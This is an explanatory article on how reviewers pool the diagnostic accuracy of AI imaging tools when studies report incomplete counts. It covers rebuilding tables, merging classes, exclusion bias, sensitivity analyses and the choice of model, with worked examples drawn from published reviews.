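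The counts determine how much weight each study gets. Within a study, the log-odds of sensitivity have a variance of about 1/TP + 1/FN, which is 0.625 when a tool detects 8 of 10 cases and 0.0625 when it detects 80 of 100. If true sensitivity were the same in every study, the larger study would get ten times the weight. If the true log-odds varied between studies with a variance of 0.5, the combined variances would be 1.125 and 0.5625, and the larger study would get only twice the weight. Wrong totals, such as the doubled ones in the review of heart scans, distort this calculation even when the percentages are right.

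Estimating five unknowns also requires a reasonable number of studies. Othman and Alolayan could not get usable estimates from the model for four of their seven signs, each of which had only three to five studies. Leaving out incomplete studies can therefore make the preferred method unusable, even if including them would not have changed the average.

The spread between studies matters to a hospital as much as the average does. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tools that predict from scans whether treatment before surgery has cleared a tumour from the gullet. In tests on outside patient groups, the pooled sensitivity was 73% (95% confidence interval 61% to 81%). The prediction interval, which estimates where the true sensitivity in a similar new study would fall, ran from 34% to 93%.

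### Asking the authors

Only the researchers who ran a study can settle what its table contained. They can also name the threshold, which can't be worked out from percentages, but many don't answer. *Comparative accuracy of artificial intelligence versus manual interpretation in detecting pulmonary hypertension* (Ahmed, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tools that look for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. When essential data were missing, the reviewers emailed the corresponding author, sent a reminder after two weeks, and excluded the study if they had no reply within four weeks of the first email.

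Reviewers rarely publish how many authors reply to requests for missing data. One exception is *Deep Learning–Assisted Automated Diagnosis of Osteoporosis Based on Computed Tomography Scans*, in which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) could not rebuild the tables for 4 of their 24 studies and obtained no data for any of the four after writing to the authors. With only four studies, the true success rate could be as high as about 49%, so the result shows only that reviewers should not count on a reply. Li and colleagues also emailed authors but still had to exclude four papers whose counts were unavailable.

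### Rebuilding the table or reading a curve

Reviewers may still be able to include a study when its authors do not supply the missing counts. Taylor and colleagues argue that reviewers should not automatically exclude studies with incomplete reporting, because equations can often recover the missing values. Cochrane supports a similar approach through its review software, RevMan, which has a calculator for rebuilding tables. According to Cochrane's *Introduction to meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* (2023), the calculator needs either sensitivity and specificity or the likelihood ratios, plus either the sizes of the groups with and without the condition or the prevalence and the total. Cochrane's official guide to reviews of diagnostic accuracy is the *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

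Rebuilding the table is quick and keeps the study in the analysis, but a reviewer can easily take the total from the wrong test set or apply a percentage to the wrong class. JBI, an Australia-based organisation that publishes a manual for evidence reviews, recommends that two reviewers extract data independently. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Tongue Cancer*, had all three reviewers do the reconstructions separately and compare results. Rebuilding the table while waiting for an author's reply is also worthwhile, because if the author sends the true counts, the reviewer can see how well the reconstruction worked and judge the others accordingly.

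Farahani and colleagues could pool 72 of their 104 studies of brain-tumour tools by using data from emails, rebuilt tables and points read off curves. For the more common of two genetic features, the pooled sensitivity was 80% and the specificity 85%.

Tables read from curves need the most caution. When a meta-analysis mixes the best points from some curves with tables from thresholds the developers fixed beforehand, the bias from picking those points is harder to interpret, because the pooled figure describes neither the best the tools could do nor how they would perform in use. Reading every curve at the same specificity, such as 90%, avoids picking the best point, but the model would then underestimate how much specificity varies because those studies would all have the same value.

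### Merging classes

If a paper prints a matrix with three or more classes, merging them gives exact counts with no rounding. Zhu and colleagues did this for most of their studies of macular degeneration and used percentages and totals for the few without such a matrix. The difficulty is that one matrix can give several two-by-two tables. Suppose a tool classifies 300 eyes as normal, dry disease or wet disease:

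| True state | Called normal | Called dry | Called wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Dry | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Wet | 2 | 13 | 85 |

If the question is whether any disease is present, sensitivity is 188/200, or 94%, and specificity is 90/100, or 90%. If the question is whether the disease is wet, the answer depends on how the reviewer treats the other eyes:

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity |
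|---|---|---|
| Wet against dry, leaving out eyes called normal | 85/98 = 86.7% | 80/90 = 88.9% |
| Wet against dry, counting "normal" as "not wet" | 85/100 = 85.0% | 90/100 = 90.0% |
| Wet against all other eyes | 85/100 = 85.0% | 188/200 = 94.0% |

The first row hides the two wet eyes that the tool called normal, which are its most dangerous errors. The specificity in the last row depends on how many normal eyes the study included. With 1,000 instead of 100, and the same error rates, it would be 97.3%. Reviewers who merge classes should therefore use one rule for every study and state it.

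Wang and colleagues reported how they turned each three-class matrix into three tables, one each for osteoporosis, osteopenia (a milder loss of bone) and normal bone, compared with the other two classes combined. Pooled sensitivity was 88% for osteoporosis and 95% for normal bone, but only 81% for osteopenia. A middle category is often the hardest to classify because a tool can err in both directions.

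### Pooling the AUC instead

Reviewers can also keep incomplete studies by pooling their AUCs, which needs a standard error for each AUC but no two-by-two table. Ahmed and colleagues pooled AUCs as well as sensitivity and specificity. The degrees of freedom in their statistical tests imply 17 comparisons behind the pooled difference in AUC between AI and conventional reading, but only 7 data sets behind the pooled sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 91%. A reader who sees "12 studies" and "7,459 patients" in the abstract could assume that all of them contributed to those two percentages.

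A pooled AUC uses more of the evidence than pooled sensitivity and specificity do, but a clinic can't work out from it how many patients the tool would miss. It makes sense to publish both if the reviewers state how many studies each is based on.

### What exclusion does to the result

If a study's counts are missing for a reason unrelated to its accuracy, perhaps a journal's word limit, leaving it out makes the pooled estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the reason is related to its accuracy, leaving it out can bias the estimate in either direction. Developers whose tool has poor sensitivity at any usable threshold may prefer to publish only an AUC, and excluding their study would make the pooled sensitivity too high. Machine-learning papers that test on clean public images may omit the counts out of habit and report very high accuracy. Excluding those papers would lower the estimate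 and probably bring it closer to what a hospital would see.

The following example has six studies, each with 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients.

| Study | What the paper gives | TP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four counts | 92 | 85 |
| B | Four counts | 90 | 88 |
| C | Four counts | 88 | 90 |
| D | Four counts | 90 | 85 |
| E | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%, class totals | 80 | 90 |
| F | Accuracy 85%, class totals | 70 to 100 | 100 to 70 |

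The tool in Study F made 30 errors, which could be all missed cases, all false alarms, or any mixture. Adding up the counts is cruder than fitting the bivariate model, but when the studies are the same size it is good enough to show the direction of the effect.

| Choice | Studies | Pooled sensitivity | Pooled specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude E and F | 4 | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| Rebuild E, exclude F | 5 | 88.0% | 87.6% |
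| Rebuild E, count F's errors as missed cases | 6 | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| Rebuild E, count F's errors as false alarms | 6 | 90.0% | 84.7% |

Excluding study E raises pooled sensitivity by two points for no good reason, since the paper gives everything needed to rebuild the table. Study F is harder to handle because its possible counts put pooled sensitivity anywhere from 85% to 90%, and excluding it gives 88% without showing that range. The two extremes for F move sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions, so no single table for F gives the highest value of both.

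Excluded studies are not always small. One of the four that Wang and colleagues left out had test sets of 267 and 347 cases. Exclusion can also remove most of the evidence. Othman and Alolayan included 37 studies in their review but could pool only 10. Most of the other 27 gave just an odds ratio, a correlation or a p-value for the link between a sign and the injury.

### Do studies with and without tables give different results?

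A direct test would compare the accuracy of included and excluded studies, but the sensitivity of the excluded ones is often missing. Aggarwal, Sounderajah and colleagues (2021) came closest to such a test in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a review of 503 studies. They pooled published percentages whether or not a paper printed its counts. For three conditions, they also pooled the few patient groups with printed tables.

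| Condition | All studies: sensitivity, specificity | Studies with tables: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis on chest X-ray | 99.8%, 100% | 95%, 97% (4 groups, 1 study) |
| Collapsed lung on chest X-ray | 71.8%, 91.8% | 70%, 94% (5 groups, 2 studies) |
| Glaucoma on photographs of the eye | 88.3%, 91.8% | 94%, 95% (6 groups, 1 study) |

For tuberculosis, relying on printed tables raises the number of missed cases from 2 to 50 per 1,000. For glaucoma, it roughly halves the number, from 117 to 60. The results for collapsed lung are about the same either way. This doesn't suggest that studies with tables are consistently better or worse, but the evidence is weak because two of the three rows compare a whole field with a single study.

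The two columns also differ in method. Aggarwal and colleagues pooled the raw percentages in the first column with a technique that can give results outside the range 0% to 100%, and their confidence interval for sensitivity to collapsed lung ran from 43.3% to 100.4%. The bivariate model avoids this because it uses log-odds, which always convert back to a percentage between 0% and 100%.

Reviewers could make a better comparison with the AUC, which papers without a complete table often report. Farahani and colleagues list an AUC or a similar score for most of their 104 studies, and a supplement shows which ones entered the meta-analysis. If the unpooled studies had clearly lower AUCs than the pooled ones, the pooled sensitivity and specificity would probably be too high. Similar AUCs would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out bias, since tools with the same AUC can work at very different thresholds.

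### Rerunning the analysis with every possible table

When a table is uncertain, reviewers can fit the model once for each version of it and see whether the conclusion changes. Othman and Alolayan did this for one sign, a narrowing of the canal that carries the nerve. They checked whether each study's four counts added up to its total. In one study of 178 teeth, the counts were TP 0, FN 9, FP 9 and TN 169, which add up to 187. They fitted the model with each of three corrections, and also without the study.

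| Handling of the study | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce TN from 169 to 160 | 2.67 | 0.98 to 7.28 |
| Reduce FN from 9 to 0 | 3.48 | 1.24 to 9.77 |
| Reduce FP from 9 to 0 | 3.48 | 1.24 to 9.77 |
| Leave the study out | 3.10 | 1.06 to 9.01 |

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of seeing the sign in an injured patient divided by the odds of seeing it in an uninjured one, so a value of 1 means the sign is useless. Only the first interval includes 1. Othman and Alolayan chose that version for their main results because it is the most cautious, and they describe the sign's value as unproven.

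The same study's tables for four other signs also support the first version. Each includes 9 teeth with nerve injury and 169 without. Reducing FN to 0 would leave no injured teeth, which contradicts those tables. The suspicious TN of 169 equals the number of uninjured teeth, which suggests that someone entered the class total instead of the true negatives. Subtracting the 9 false positives gives a TN of 160.

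The third correction fits the class totals but implies that no tooth in the study showed the sign, so the study would contain no information about it. This correction raises the pooled odds ratio only because the reviewers followed the common practice of adding 0.5 to every cell of a table that contains a zero. With 0.5 added, the study's own odds ratio is 17.8, compared with 0.9 for the first version, so the apparent statistical significance in that row comes partly from this adjustment.

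A reviewer with several uncertain studies can first run the analysis with the least favourable table for every study, then with the most favourable. If the conclusion holds both times, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. If it doesn't, a script can run every combination. Five studies with four possible tables each give only 1,024. The reviewer can also run the analysis on printed tables alone, then add the rebuilt ones, and finally the points read off curves. A jump in the result at the last step would suggest that the choice of points on the curves is responsible.

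### When a paper gives several tables

When a paper tests several models, each model has its own table, and which one is chosen can matter far more than rounding. Jeong and colleagues used the best model from each tongue-cancer study in their main analysis, then compared the average results with those of the worst models.

| Models chosen | Average sensitivity | Average specificity |
|---|---|---|
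| Best in each study | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| Worst in each study | 58.9% | 74.6% |

The best models would miss about 18 of every 100 cases, and the worst about 41. Jeong and colleagues concluded that the comparison supported the overall validity of their pooled results, which is hard to accept when sensitivity differed by 22.6 points. However, the gap overstates the likely error, because the worst model in a paper is often a simple baseline that nobody intended to use. These are also unweighted averages, so a study of 40 patients counts as much as one of 400.

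A fairer choice is the model that the developers selected before they saw the test results. If the paper does not identify it, the next best option is a rule that ignores performance. Li and colleagues replaced the highest-AUC model in each paper with the first eligible one and found modest decreases in average performance. They could make this comparison for only 16 of 27 internal test sets and 10 of 16 external ones, because many papers did not give usable counts for the other models.

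Using all the tables is also a poor solution unless the analysis accounts for overlapping patients. Wang and colleagues treated results from different models as independent, even within the same study. If a study tests two models on the same 100 scans, the pooled analysis counts those patients twice, and its confidence interval is probably too narrow. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by including only the main model from each study.
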